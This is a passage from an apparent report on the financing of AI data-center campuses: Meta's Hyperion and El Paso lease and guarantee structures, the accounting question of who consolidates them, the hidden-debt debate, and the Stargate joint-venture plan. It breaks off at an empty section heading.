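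At Hyperion, the electricity contract is a more promising source of leverage for the majority owner, because Laidley, which signed it, now belongs to the venture. The 15-year contract allows up to three five-year extensions, and Laidley owes termination payments if it leaves early. If Blue Owl's funds could direct Laidley on their own, which no public document establishes, they could in principle end the contract and leave Meta's computers without their main power supply. Partners usually treat the loss of a vital contract as a reserved matter, so Meta likely has a veto. Cutting off the power would also almost certainly breach the lease.

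BlackRock's funds seem to have less influence over the power at El Paso. Meta is paying for a 366-megawatt gas plant next to the site, according to Argus Media's *Meta funds El Paso nat gas plant as interim power fix* (2026). El Paso Electric, the local utility, plans to use the plant to supply only the data center for five years from 2027. The utility or a breakdown at the plant could interrupt the supply. The report describes no role for BlackRock in the plant or the supply, though the venture may still be a party to the supply contract.

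All of these routes would also hurt the investors. Meta's rent is the only income either campus is expected to have for years, and it has to cover the interest on the bonds. An owner that stopped Meta's work without a legal right would put that rent at risk and could owe damages.

The majority owner's position would be much stronger if Meta broke the lease, for instance by not paying rent. A landlord can normally end a lease after a serious breach, but the tenant usually gets notice and time to fix the breach, and it can dispute the claim in court. Each leased property at Hyperion has its own lease term, so a breach at one building might not affect the others unless the contracts link them. A dispute over a large commercial lease can easily last longer than a training run, which typically takes weeks or months, so Meta could finish the run in the meantime, or save the partly trained model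 and continue at another campus.

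## How leases and residual value guarantees keep a campus with its tenant

A lease gives a tenant possession, the right to occupy a building and keep others out, usually including the owner. Meta's leases cover both campuses in full. Each lasts four years, and Meta can extend it four times, to 20 years in all. Only Meta holds these options, so the owner can't refuse an extension to bring in a tenant it prefers. Meta can also leave, but it has guaranteed much of the campuses' value, so leaving would become more expensive as data-center values fell.

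### One lease for each building

*Meta-morphed*, by the structured-finance specialist Kothari, identifies the landlord in the Hyperion leases as Laidley, the company at the bottom of the ownership chain, and the tenant as Pelican Leap LLC, a wholly owned Meta subsidiary. Pelican Leap has a separate lease on each of 11 buildings and pays tax, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent. According to Earthjustice, Meta itself guarantees the rent, which matters because a subsidiary set up to sign leases may own very little.

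In *Study*, the investment newsletter findvalue23 relays S&P's account of the lease terms and gives June 1, 2029, as the start date. Five four-year periods from then would end in May 2049, the month the Hyperion bonds mature. Meta expects the first capacity at El Paso in 2028, and that campus's bonds mature 20 years later, in November 2048. Although Meta has promised to stay only four years, whoever arranged the debt evidently planned for it to stay the full 20 years.

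Clifford Chance, a law firm that worked on the Hyperion financing, argues in *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026) that the rating of a data-center bond is in substance a rating of the lease. It therefore advises lenders to agree in advance that, if they foreclose on the building, a tenant who keeps paying can stay. If Hyperion's contracts follow this advice, Meta's computers would keep running even if bondholders took the campus from Blue Owl's funds.

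### Why the first term is four years

Hyperscale leases typically last at least 10 years, according to the property news site Bisnow. Meta's leases are shorter, and IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026) attributes this to fears that chips will quickly become obsolete and that AI may not make money. The trade publication Capacity puts the useful life of the chips in these buildings at three to five years. Meta will therefore have to decide about each lease around the time it decides whether to fill the building with new machines.

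Accounting is the other reason. The Wall Street Journal article that Earthjustice attached to its motion reports that Meta kept the right to leave every four years so that the rent would not count as a long-term liability. US rules let a tenant leave extensions out of the liability until they are "reasonably certain". Meta reported $12.31 billion of rent for Hyperion's first four years, while 20 years at the same annual rate would come to about $62 billion. Leases that have not started are also not yet on balance sheets, and Moody's Ratings (2026) counted $662 billion of them at Meta and four other large technology companies.

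Accounting was probably at least as important a motive as the flexibility Meta cites, because the right to leave is worth much less to a tenant that has also guaranteed the building's value.

Meta pays for this arrangement through its rent, which has to cover a higher interest rate. The Journal compared the 6.58% rate on the Hyperion bonds with about 5.5% on a similar Meta bond, a difference of roughly $300 million in interest in the first full year. findvalue23 estimates the extra cost over the life of the bonds at $6.5 billion, which is too high because it assumes that Beignet Investor repays no principal until the bonds mature.

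### Delays and cost overruns

If construction runs late, Meta must still pay full rent but is compensated gradually through credits, according to findvalue23. Clifford Chance recommends a similar method for power cuts. The tenant pays in full, the landlord pays its lenders, and the tenant's credit comes out of the remaining cash before the owners receive anything.

Suppose a building rents for $300 million a year and opens six months late. Meta pays $150 million in rent before it can use the building, and the venture then owes it a credit for that amount. If Hyperion's credits work as Clifford Chance recommends, the venture still pays bondholders on time, but Blue Owl's funds receive their profits later and Meta has to wait for its credit.

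Meta also pays construction costs above 105% of the budget, or $28.35 billion on a $27 billion budget. If the campus cost $31 billion, Meta would pay the last $2.65 billion alone. The owners would probably share the first $1.35 billion of the overrun in proportion to their stakes, with Blue Owl paying about $1.1 billion.

These terms are second-hand, and findvalue23 makes at least one probable mistake elsewhere, by placing Meta's 20% stake in Beignet Investor. Kothari also concludes that Meta bears the project's risks, from delay to non-renewal, but he too relies on published accounts of the deal, so his agreement isn't independent confirmation. The terms do make sense for a venture in which Meta manages construction, because an investor would be reluctant to pay for overruns that its partner can best prevent.

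### How the guarantee works

A residual value guarantee (RVG) is a promise to pay the owner if a property is worth less than a set threshold after the tenant leaves. Lenders need something like this at Hyperion because, as Clifford Chance explains, rating agencies give little or no credit for lease extensions that the tenant can decline. The firm lists Hyperion among deals whose leases run until the bonds mature, but Meta's initial terms end 16 years earlier, so the description fits only if the guarantee is treated as a substitute for the missing rent. Lenders seem to have treated it that way, since Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) credits the guarantee with starting a bidding war to provide the debt.

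For each building, the most Meta can owe is:

**payment = max(0, threshold − fair value)**

The "max" means the payment is never negative, so the owner owes Meta nothing if the building is worth more than the threshold. The payment becomes due only if Meta ends or does not renew a lease during the first 16 years and other conditions, which Meta has not published, are met.

Take an invented building with a threshold of $3 billion. Meta leaves at the end of year four, when the building is worth $2.2 billion, so it pays the owner $0.8 billion. Other values give these results:

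| Building's value when Meta leaves | Meta pays | Owner's total |
|---|---|---|
| $3.4 billion | nothing | $3.4 billion |
| $3.0 billion | nothing | $3.0 billion |
| $2.2 billion | $0.8 billion | $3.0 billion |
| $1.0 billion | $2.0 billion | $3.0 billion |
| nothing | $3.0 billion | $3.0 billion |

Below the threshold, Meta bears the whole fall in value and the owner always ends up with $3 billion, so the owner has little financial reason to hold out for a better price. If a sale sets the fair value, the owner would do as well from a quick sale at $1 billion as from a slow one at $2.2 billion, but the quick sale would require Meta to pay $1.2 billion more. The unpublished conditions probably include rules for a proper sale or an independent valuation, since Meta had good reason to insist on them.

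The threshold also falls over time. If it fell to $2 billion by year 12, Meta could leave the same $2.2 billion building without paying anything. Because Meta describes the shortfall property by property, a valuable building may not make up for a weak one. If Meta left two buildings with thresholds of $3 billion each, one worth $3.4 billion and the other $2.2 billion, it would owe $0.8 billion, compared with $0.4 billion if the guarantee covered the pair together.

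The actual thresholds start at about $28 billion for Hyperion and about $13 billion for El Paso. Each slightly exceeds the campus's bonds ($27.3 billion and about $12.5 billion), which supports Kothari's view that the guarantee is meant to cover the debt. El Paso's threshold is below its $14 billion development cost, so the thresholds are less likely to be based on construction budgets.

Meta has recorded no liability for the Hyperion guarantee because it does not consider a payment probable. New Constructs' *Closing A New Accounting Loophole Residual Value Guarantees* (2026) accuses Meta of using such guarantees to hide billions of dollars of potential liabilities. Meta discloses the threshold in the notes to its accounts, so "hide" is too strong, but someone reading only the balance sheet would miss it.

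### Rent compared with interest

Hyperion's initial rent of $12.31 billion averages about $3.08 billion a year. Interest on the bonds starts at about $1.8 billion a year, so the rent is about 1.7 times the interest. That leaves nearly $1.3 billion a year for repaying principal, the venture's costs and the owners' profits.

The repayment schedule is not public. If Beignet Investor repaid the debt like a mortgage, in equal annual payments over 20 years, each payment would be about $2.5 billion, and it would still owe roughly $24 billion in 2033 because the first four years of rent would have gone mostly to interest. Bondholders depend on Meta's later decisions, or on its guarantee, for nearly all of their principal.

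Meta's rent and any guarantee payment go to the venture, of which Meta owns 20%, but Beignet Investor owes the bonds. If the sale of the campus and the guarantee together brought in $28 billion in 2033 and the venture split it 80/20, Beignet Investor would receive $22.4 billion, too little to repay $24 billion of debt. Yet S&P concluded that the guarantee would be enough to repay the remaining debt "in most plausible cases", according to testimony in Earthjustice's filing. The venture agreement therefore probably requires the venture to pay Beignet Investor before Meta.

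Meta did not give the rent when it announced the El Paso venture. Interest there is about $0.94 billion a year, so the same ratio of rent to interest would put the rent at roughly $1.6 billion a year.

### The choice in 2033

At the end of May 2033, Meta can extend all of the Hyperion leases, extend some of them or leave. It will probably have to decide earlier, because leases normally require notice.

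Suppose that the threshold has fallen to $24 billion by then and that four more years would again cost $12.3 billion in rent. Both figures are assumptions, since neither the rate at which the threshold declines nor the rent for later terms is public. Meta's choice would then depend heavily on the value of the campus:

| Value of the campus in 2033 | Cost of leaving | Rent for four more years |
|---|---|---|
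| $26 billion | nothing | $12.3 billion |
| $15 billion | $9 billion | $12.3 billion |
| $10 billion | $14 billion | $12.3 billion |

If the campus were worth $15 billion, Meta could keep more than 2,000 megawatts of data center for four years for $3.3 billion more than it would pay to leave. If the campus were worth $10 billion, Meta would pay more to leave than to stay, even if it didn't use the buildings. This comparison ignores running costs and the fact that Meta would pay the rent gradually. Staying would also only postpone the guarantee, though its threshold would be lower in 2037.

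Meta is least likely to owe anything under the residual value guarantee when demand for data centers is strong, but Meta will probably want to keep using the campus then. Earthjustice points out that weak demand for AI is the most likely reason for Meta to leave and would also reduce the campus's value. The right to leave is therefore poor insurance against an AI slump. It would be more useful if Meta had a problem of its own, such as a failed AI strategy, while other companies still wanted the space.

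Blue Owl's funds have no decision to make if Meta stays, but if it leaves, they must try to sell the campus. The proceeds go first to the bondholders and then to the funds. The Journal reported that Meta would cover any shortfall in repaying the bondholders and in returning Blue Owl's investment plus a modest profit. Alexey Teplukhin, a Blue Owl managing director, told the Journal that the firm aims for "a fixed-income risk with an equity-like return." Whether the published threshold is high enough to cover these amounts depends on how quickly it declines compared with the debt.

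Bondholders can't control whether Meta stays. S&P called Meta's departure before 2049 the key risk in the deal. If Meta left and the campus sold for a low price, bondholders would rely on Meta's ability to pay a large sum when its AI business might be in trouble. The 16-year limit on the guarantee fits the lease periods, since the last decision comes in 2045. If Meta extends the lease then, it owes rent until the bonds mature, and if it doesn't, the guarantee should still apply.

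If Meta left, Entergy's other customers could also be affected, though they have no part in the financing. Meta's guarantee of the buildings' value protects the venture but not them. Kunkel, the energy consultant, warned that Laidley's owners might not find a buyer and might then end the power contract early. She could not tell whether the termination payments owed to Entergy would rank ahead of payments to investors. If investors were paid first, too little might be left for Entergy, and its other customers could bear some of the cost of the gas plants.

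### Is Meta the owner in substance?

Kothari asks why a tenant that can leave after four years should have to pay for the building's later loss of value. If the payment compensates the owner for lost rent, he argues, the parties may have intended a lease that Meta could not cancel. David Gonzales, an analyst at Moody's, similarly told IFR that the accounting was "not in line with the expected economics" of the deal.

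The argument is strong about losses, because Meta bears risks that an owner normally takes. It pays for large overruns and for a building that opens late, and if it leaves, it also pays for any fall in value below the threshold.

Gains are shared differently from losses. If Meta leaves a campus worth $10 billion more than the threshold, its 20% claim on the venture's profits entitles it to only part of that gain, and most of the rest should go to Blue Owl's investors. The same is true after 20 years, when the bonds should be repaid and the buildings may have decades of use left. Meta could benefit from rising values in the meantime if its later rents are fixed below the market, but it hasn't published those rents. It also can't sell the campus or borrow against it as a sole owner could. "Owner in substance" fairly describes Meta's exposure to losses and its use of the site until 2049, but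 not its claim on the property.

Meta's right to leave can instead be read as giving others future control of the campus. S&P's treatment of Meta's own debt gives this reading some support. IFR reports that S&P added nothing to that debt for the guarantee, because an outside appraisal valued the campus well above the threshold. If the appraisal is right, Meta could leave without paying, and Blue Owl's funds could sell the campus to one of Meta's competitors. But the appraisal was made in 2025 or earlier, when the campus was still under construction, and it could easily be wrong about the market in 2033. By August 2026, S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) listed residual value guarantees among the arrangements that complicate credit analysis.

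Even if Meta could leave for free, it would give up control of the buildings only if it chose to leave, which is unlikely in 2033. Meta is expanding Hyperion around the venture's buildings, and more than 2,000 megawatts of capacity would be hard to replace quickly. It is more plausible that Meta would use its 11 separate leases to keep most of the buildings and give up a few. The venture could then bring in another AI company next door.

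Meta could also keep the leases and let another company use the computing power. In July 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported early talks about a data-center lease between Meta and Anthropic, which wanted an option to cancel early. The report did not link the talks to Hyperion or El Paso. But Meta has called itself the "initial sole occupant" of El Paso, which allows for other occupants later. If Meta rented out capacity there, Anthropic or another customer could choose which models to train while Meta remained the tenant and BlackRock's funds remained the majority owner.

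## How accounting rules decide who controls a campus vehicle

Meta's balance sheet shows its 20% of the Hyperion venture as a single investment and leaves out the campus. Meta reports it this way because it concluded that it does not control the venture under a test in section 810 of the US accounting code (ASC 810). A company that controls an entity under this test must consolidate it, adding all of the entity's assets and debts to its own accounts, even if it owns only a small share.

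Suppose the SPV for Larch Creek, the invented campus where a pension fund owns 80% and a developer owns 20%, has spent $10 billion, funded by $8 billion of loans and $2 billion of equity. If the developer doesn't consolidate the SPV, its balance sheet shows only a $400 million stake in it. If the developer does consolidate it, the balance sheet shows a $10 billion campus, $8 billion of debt and $1.6 billion of equity that belongs to the pension fund. The developer's legal rights and obligations are the same in both cases, but its reported debt differs by $8 billion.

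### Votes, power and benefits

The owner with more than half of an ordinary company's votes usually consolidates it. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting rules, makes an exception when minority owners have a real right to take part in the company's main decisions (FASB 2015).

EY (2024), the accounting firm that audits Meta, explains in its guide that accountants almost always begin by checking whether an entity is a variable interest entity (VIE), one whose control cannot be determined from voting shares alone. An entity can be a VIE if it has too little equity to support itself, if someone protects its owners from losses, or if its owners lack power over the decisions that matter. According to Deloitte's *Highlights of the 2025 AICPA & CIMA Conference* (2025), Ella Karafiat, an accountant at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), said that a company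 set up to build, own and run a single data center is typically a VIE.

The next task is to find the primary beneficiary, the party that must consolidate the VIE. Combined with the guidance in BDO's *Control and Consolidation*, the analysis runs roughly as follows:

1. Work out which risks the entity creates by design and passes on to the parties with a stake in it.
2. Identify the activities that most affect its economic performance.
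3. Find out who has the power to direct those activities.
4. Check whether that party could also bear significant losses or receive significant gains.

EY's guide calls the last two conditions "power" and "benefits", although "benefits" includes losses. The primary beneficiary must have both, so a guarantor that could lose billions but directs nothing important does not consolidate the entity. An entity can have no primary beneficiary, for example if two unrelated owners must agree on all the most important decisions.

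At Larch Creek, the pension fund would consolidate the SPV if control depended on votes. But if the developer directed the SPV's most important activities and had guaranteed its loans, the developer would probably have to consolidate the whole SPV, even though it holds only 20% of the equity.

### Why Meta does not consolidate Hyperion

Meta classifies the Hyperion venture as a variable interest entity (VIE) but has not published its reason. The most likely reason is Meta's residual value guarantee, which protects the venture's owners from losses. A shortage of equity is less likely, because Beignet Investor, on Blue Owl's side, owes the bonds, and the venture itself seems to get its construction money as equity from its owners.

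Meta almost certainly meets the "benefits" condition too, since it owns a fifth of the venture and has guaranteed up to about $28 billion of the campus's value. Its case for not consolidating the venture therefore depends on lacking power over the decisions that most affect the venture's performance. In its first-quarter 2026 report, Meta said that those decisions are about remarketing the campus, and that it is not the primary beneficiary because it cannot direct them.

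Karafiat's remarks make it easier to see how much depends on the choice of remarketing. She listed four kinds of activity that may matter most for a company that owns a data center. Applied to Hyperion, they give different answers:

| Activity | Who seems to direct it | Would Meta consolidate if it mattered most? |
|---|---|---|
| Construction and development | Meta, as construction manager | Probably |
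| Leasing | Both sides agreed to the first leases; Meta alone chooses whether to extend them | Unclear |
| Operations and maintenance | Meta, as property manager | Probably |
| Remarketing | Blue Owl's side, perhaps with Meta's consent | No |

The two "probably" answers depend on Meta's unpublished management contracts. If the venture's board makes the main decisions and Meta only carries them out, Meta may not have power, in the accounting sense, over construction or operations.

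There is a good argument that remarketing matters most. While Meta is the tenant, its rent does not depend on how well it maintains the buildings, and it pays the running costs and, reportedly, large construction overruns. The main uncertainty for the venture is what the campus will earn or sell for after Meta leaves. Meta has committed to only $12.31 billion of rent on a campus that will cost about $27 billion, so a large part of the venture's return depends on later tenants, later extensions or a sale. The four-year leases keep later rent out of Meta's lease liabilities, but they also make it much easier to argue that remarketing matters most than if Meta had signed for 20 years with no right to leave.

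The best objection is that Meta alone decides whether any remarketing happens. If it extends every lease four times, Blue Owl's side will have no reason to look for a new tenant until about 2049. Meta's choice to stay or leave probably affects the venture's income more than any negotiation with a later tenant. An accountant could reply that a tenant who uses an option in its lease is acting as a customer, not directing the landlord's business. Meta's published explanation does not address this objection.

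The guarantee raises another difficulty because Meta makes up any shortfall below the threshold. If the campus is worth less than the threshold, skillful remarketing would save Meta money without earning the venture any more. Meta could answer that the accounting test concerns changes in the campus's value before the parties divide any losses. Meta also considers a guarantee payment improbable, which implies that it expects the campus to be worth more than the threshold, in which case a better sale price would benefit the owners.

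Remarketing would also matter less if only Meta could use the campus. *Beyond the hype* (deepquarry and McKenna, 2026) reports that Jonathan Weil, a Wall Street Journal columnist, questioned in November 2025 whether buildings designed for Meta's AI work were really general-purpose property. This objection seems weaker, because other AI companies rent very large data centers and would probably want one with more than 2,000 megawatts of power. They might have to replace some of the cooling or network equipment, which would lower what they would pay.

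Meta's conclusion looks like a permissible reading of the rules, but not the only one. Companies must keep reassessing who the primary beneficiary is, so that conclusion could change if the partners rewrote their agreement.

A separate rule could have put the campus on Meta's balance sheet during construction. Under the lease standard, ASC 842, a future tenant that controls a building during construction must account for it as the owner. Karafiat said that companies should weigh all relevant factors, not only those the standard lists. One listed factor is control of the land, which Meta had transferred to the venture, and this suggests that Meta did not control the campus. But Meta also managed construction and reportedly had to pay for cost overruns, which suggests that it did, so applying this rule also requires judgment.

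### What the $45.99 billion figure includes

Companies that have a stake in a VIE but do not consolidate it must publish the most they could lose. Meta put this amount at $45.99 billion for Hyperion at the end of March 2026:

| Part of the exposure | Amount | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's equity stake | $2.37 billion | 5% |
| Rent for the first four years | $12.31 billion | 27% |
| Maximum payment under the RVG | about $28 billion | 61% |
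| Construction money still to pay | about $3.3 billion (implied) | 7% |

Only the equity stake appears as an asset on Meta's balance sheet. The total, which also includes Meta's remaining payments, barely changed from $45.95 billion three months earlier, because paying for construction raised the value of the stake while reducing what Meta still had to pay.

Meta is very unlikely to lose the full amount. The guarantee would cost $28 billion only if every building became worthless while the threshold was at its starting level, but the threshold falls over time and Meta's leases run until 2033. The rent also buys Meta four years of use, so it is a loss only to the extent that Meta doesn't need the space. But the figure excludes rent for later lease periods, and it probably excludes construction overruns because it uses estimated costs. The total is best read as the sum of Meta's current commitments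 to the venture, regardless of how likely each payment is.

The total equals more than three-quarters of the $58.75 billion of long-term debt that Meta reported at the same date. But it is only about a third of the $130 billion to $145 billion that Meta expected to invest in 2026, according to Verdict (2026). These figures predate the El Paso venture, which added a guarantee of about $13 billion.

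### What EY wrote about the judgment

EY accepted Meta's accounting for the Hyperion venture but identified it as a "critical audit matter" in its report on Meta's 2025 accounts. Auditors use this label for material items that involved especially challenging, subjective or complex judgments. EY wrote that auditing Meta's approach was "especially challenging due to the significant judgment required" in deciding which activities most affect the venture's performance and whether Meta has the power to direct them.

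The Wall Street Journal called this a "red flag" and reported that such a label is rare for a single high-profile transaction at a major client, according to an excerpt in Slashdot's *Meta Auditor EY Raised Red Flag on Data-Center Accounting* (2026). deepquarry and McKenna disagree with the "red flag" description, because nothing in the auditing standard links critical audit matters with questionable accounting and EY did not say whether Meta's approach was aggressive. They also cite Miguel Minutti-Meza, an accounting professor, who says most research finds that investors learn little from critical audit matters.

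deepquarry and McKenna seem right about what the label means, but this one is more informative than most. It was new in the 2025 accounts and concerned one unusual transaction, and only a handful of S&P 500 companies had more such matters than the year before. EY also located the difficulty in the same place as Meta's critics, in the choice of the activity that matters most. It did not explain why it found Meta's answer persuasive, so outsiders can see that the question was hard but not how EY resolved it.

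### Is this hidden debt?

Meta's critics argue that its accounts don't reflect the substance of the deal. The Journal's February report called Meta's claim to lack power "debatable", because Meta knows how to run AI data centers and Blue Owl is a financier. TecnoAndroid's *Hyperion*, which summarizes the Journal's earlier criticism, adds that Meta bears the risk of delays and unexpected costs and has protected bondholders in case it leaves. These are good reasons to think that Meta meets the "benefits" condition, but knowing how to run a data center does not give Meta the right to choose the next tenant.

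Four Democratic senators, including Elizabeth Warren, complained more broadly in a letter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that the Hyperion arrangement "conceals the company's true financial condition" and lets Meta borrow more than it otherwise could (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). As an example, they noted that Meta announced up to $30 billion of its own bonds days after the venture became public. But buyers of those bonds could already read about the venture, so the sale is weak evidence that Meta misled them. It does show that Meta could raise large sums directly while Beignet Investor raised nearly as much for a campus that Meta would use.

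Consolidating the Hyperion venture would not necessarily put the $27.3 billion of bonds on Meta's balance sheet, though both sides often assume it would. At Larch Creek, the SPV that owns the campus also owes the loans. Hyperion's bonds are owed by Beignet Investor, which is an owner of the venture, not part of it. If Meta consolidated only the venture, it would report the whole campus as an asset and Blue Owl's 80% as equity that belongs to someone else. The bonds would appear only if Meta also had to consolidate Beignet Investor. A similar liability would appear if accountants treated Blue Owl's stake as debt because of the payments it is due. Both outcomes are plausible because Meta's rent and guarantee support the bonds, but each would need its own analysis.

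Estimates of total hidden debt mix several kinds of obligation. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei found $1.65 trillion of off-balance-sheet debt at Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, more than they report on their balance sheets (Stanciuc, 2026, *Big Tech is hiding $1.65tn in off-balance-sheet AI debt*). Vehicles like Hyperion's probably account for only a small part of that, even with the deals made since the Financial Times counted just over $120 billion of data-center financing in them. TechRadar's claim, in *'Subprime data center crisis' could threaten the global economy*, that much of the debt is spread across such vehicles is therefore doubtful.

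Meta's accounts suggest that the rest may be leases that have not yet started, which totaled $182.88 billion at the end of March, and $237.67 billion of other binding commitments, mostly for cloud capacity, equipment and construction. Hyperion's rent is less than 7% of the lease total. These obligations stay off the balance sheet because Meta has not yet received the buildings or services, regardless of the result of the primary-beneficiary test. Changing that test would therefore do little about most of the debt that worries Meta's critics.

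Stanciuc compares the vehicles with those that brought down the energy company Enron in 2001, but calls the companies' accounting entirely legal. Marks (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is there a pending AI 'debt bomb' crisis?*. Enron's executives used vehicles to conceal losses, whereas Meta publishes its rent commitment, its guarantee and its maximum exposure. An investor who reads the notes to Meta's accounts can add the full $45.99 billion to its debts.

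Shin argues in *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* that companies moving risk off their balance sheets have forgotten a lesson of the 2008 financial crisis. An important difference is how the vehicles borrow. Before that crisis, banks' vehicles often funded long-term loans with short-term borrowing, and they failed when lenders refused to renew it. Beignet Investor's bonds run until 2049, so its lenders cannot withdraw in the same way. The guarantees are more alike. Banks had promised to support their vehicles and had to pay when they were short of money themselves. Similarly, Meta's guarantee is most likely to cost it money during a slump in AI.

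Under the rule FASB wrote after Enron's collapse, the primary beneficiary was generally the party that bore most of a vehicle's expected losses. After the 2008 crisis, FASB decided that banks had been able to arrange the loss calculations to suit themselves, and it made power over the vehicle a requirement. The reform brought many banks' vehicles back onto their balance sheets, but it is also Meta's main reason for leaving Hyperion off its own. Under the older rule, Meta's guarantee might well have required it to consolidate the venture.

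Defenders of the arrangement also argue that some of the risk really has moved to investors. Blue Owl's investors depend on the campus's value above the threshold and after the guarantee ends, and the bondholders rely on Meta being able to pay. Another common defense is the size of the companies' income. Matt Britzman, an analyst at the broker Hargreaves Lansdown, said in City AM's *Big Tech buries billions in AI debt as bubble fears mount* that the vehicles look modest beside the cash that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft generate. He expected the four to generate almost $700 billion of operating cash flow in 2026 and invest more than $600 billion. That would leave less than $100 billion for dividends, share buybacks and unexpected costs. These figures are good evidence that Meta can pay its rent, but they are less reassuring about what would happen if a fall in AI revenue cut all four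 companies' cash flow at once.

Meta publishes these obligations, so "hidden" is too strong a word for them, but the arrangement makes companies harder to compare. Two companies could use identical campuses and report very different assets and debts if one owned its buildings and the other rented from a venture.

### What regulators and Congress have done

The SEC has asked for care and clear disclosure but has not publicly objected to Meta's accounting. In December 2025, Karafiat said that the guidance for data-center deals was not new but that companies needed to evaluate it carefully. The SEC's staff gave no formal view on particular companies' conclusions. In May 2026, Sheri York, a deputy chief accountant at the SEC, said that such deals had prompted many accounting questions to the staff and that investors needed to understand how each transaction fits together, according to Bloomberg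 Law's *SEC Calls for Clear Disclosure About AI Data Center Financing* (2026). To do that with Meta's first-quarter report, investors have to combine three notes. Hyperion appears in the note on equity investments, leases that have not yet started are in the note on commitments, and the land and buildings that probably went into the El Paso venture are in the note on property, which does not name the site.

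Wallstreetcn's *$27 billion data center project not consolidated!* (2026) reports that the SEC sent Meta a letter approving its accounting treatment of Hyperion. No other account supports this, and the article also names the wrong Treasury secretary. Meta may have consulted the SEC's accountants, since companies can do so confidentially, but the claim needs better evidence.

By December 2025, FASB had shown little sign of changing the test. It had received nearly 130 letters about 72 possible topics and had added three projects to its agenda, two of them on digital assets. The third covers the equity method, which Meta uses to value its 20% stake, but not who consolidates a VIE.

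The Office of Rep. Foster (2025) asked the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US financial regulators, to review AI risk. The senators' letter two months later asked the council's AI working group to investigate AI-related debt and to compel companies to provide financial data. In June 2026, Warren and Richard Blumenthal proposed that the Treasury's Office of Financial Research collect data on financial companies' exposure to AI (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren and Blumenthal Introduce the AI Bubble Transparency Act*, 2026). The bill, the *AI Bubble Transparency Act*, would include AI companies' off-balance-sheet liabilities in that data. Regulators could then see which banks, insurers and funds would lose money if a campus failed. The bill would not change who has to consolidate the campus.

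### Why the test reveals little about AI

ASC 810 is about the economics of a legal entity. For Hyperion, that entity owns the buildings and the power and cooling equipment, but apparently no chips. An accountant can therefore complete the test without learning which models Meta trains there, who can access them or how much computing power each project uses.

Suppose Meta trains its own models at Hyperion in 2030, then rents all its computers there to Anthropic in 2031. Anthropic would then control the workloads. But if Meta remained the tenant on the same terms and Blue Owl's side still directed remarketing, Meta would have no reason to change its conclusion about who controls the venture.

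If Meta kept all the computers for itself but the partners gave it the sole right to choose future tenants and sell buildings, then by its own reasoning it would probably have to consolidate the venture. The campus would appear on Meta's balance sheet even though the staff, machines and training jobs had not changed.

Meta's note on the venture partly explains who controls the property by identifying remarketing as a power Meta lacks and listing the services Meta provides on the site. Blue Owl's side may never publish an equivalent account, because investment funds generally report their holdings at market value instead of consolidating them, and Beignet Investor does not file regular public reports. To learn who decides what Hyperion's computers do, an outsider would need the ownership records for the chips and any contracts that give other companies access to them. ASC 810 does not require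 Meta to publish either.

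## Stargate as a joint venture: the 2025 plan and what came of it

Meta chose to sell most of each of its two campuses, though it could afford to own them. OpenAI wanted to own data centers but could not raise the money. It had relied on Microsoft for computing power since 2019, and in January 2025 it joined a plan for a joint venture, Stargate, in which it would be a part-owner, the operator and the only customer. A year later, it was getting capacity through separate contracts with other companies, and "Stargate" had become a brand name for all those contracts.

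### The January 2025 plan

President Trump presented the plan at the White House on January 21, 2025. The same day, the Japanese investment group SoftBank and OpenAI issued *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), which describes "a new company" that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States, starting with $100 billion "immediately". The first equity funders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm. SoftBank had "financial responsibility" and OpenAI "operational responsibility", and SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, was to be chairman. According to Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?*, this meant that SoftBank would raise the debt and OpenAI would run the business day to day.

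The partners wrote that they were still finalizing "definitive agreements". They said construction was under way in Texas, but Data Center Dynamics reported that the site was probably Oracle's project in Abilene, which Oracle was leasing from the developer Crusoe. The new company therefore seems to have begun with a campus it did not own.

The partners did not publish their equity shares. The known figures come from The Information, a technology news site, which reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told colleagues OpenAI and SoftBank would each commit $19 billion. OpenAI would effectively hold 40%, and Altman's comments implied the same share for SoftBank. Neither company immediately responded to Reuters' questions about the report (Mishra, 2025, *OpenAI, SoftBank each commit $19 billion to Stargate AI data center*).

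Accounts of the other two stakes conflict. Some put the contributions from Oracle and MGX at about $7 billion each, while Data Center Dynamics gives $7 billion for the two combined. If stakes were proportional to cash, $19 billion would have bought 37% of the venture in the first case and 42% in the second. Both are too close to 40% to show which account is right.

On the combined figure, equity would have covered $45 billion of the first $100 billion, and the partners expected to borrow much of the rest. OpenAI would clearly have needed new money to pay its share. It had raised only about $20 billion in total, some of it as credits for cloud computing, and it was losing money. Elon Musk said at the time that Stargate did not have the funds, though he had an obvious interest in saying so because his company xAI competes with OpenAI.

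### What joint ownership would have given OpenAI

OpenAI would have controlled the workloads and most of the operations, and formally owned a large part of the venture. Meta's position at Hyperion is similar in some ways, but OpenAI's stake would have been twice as large as Meta's, and the venture would probably have paid for the chips as well.

The best evidence that Stargate's budget included the computers is its size, which would not make sense otherwise. OpenAI later described the plan as $500 billion for 10 gigawatts, or $50 million per megawatt. That is more than three times the budget per megawatt of Meta's ventures, which apparently own no chips, and well above Cleary Gottlieb's estimate even for a data center with servers installed. The partners never announced who would own Stargate's computers.

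As a part-owner, OpenAI would have had some protection against a landlord that declined to renew a lease or sold the site to a competitor. It would also have shared in any rise in the campuses' value. It is less clear how much OpenAI could have decided alone. If votes had followed equity, with 40% each for OpenAI and SoftBank and 10% each for Oracle and MGX, OpenAI and SoftBank would each have needed either the other or both smaller owners to win a majority, since adding just one smaller owner would have brought the total to exactly half. The partners could have agreed on different voting rules, but they published no board seats or reserved matters.

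The division between finance and operations would not have resolved this. Site choice, for example, affects both a campus's cost and how well it runs, so SoftBank and OpenAI could each have claimed the decision. Microsoft also kept some influence from outside the venture. It gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive supplier but, according to Axios, kept a right of first refusal, meaning the first chance to provide capacity that OpenAI wanted to get elsewhere.

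### The dispute over sites and control

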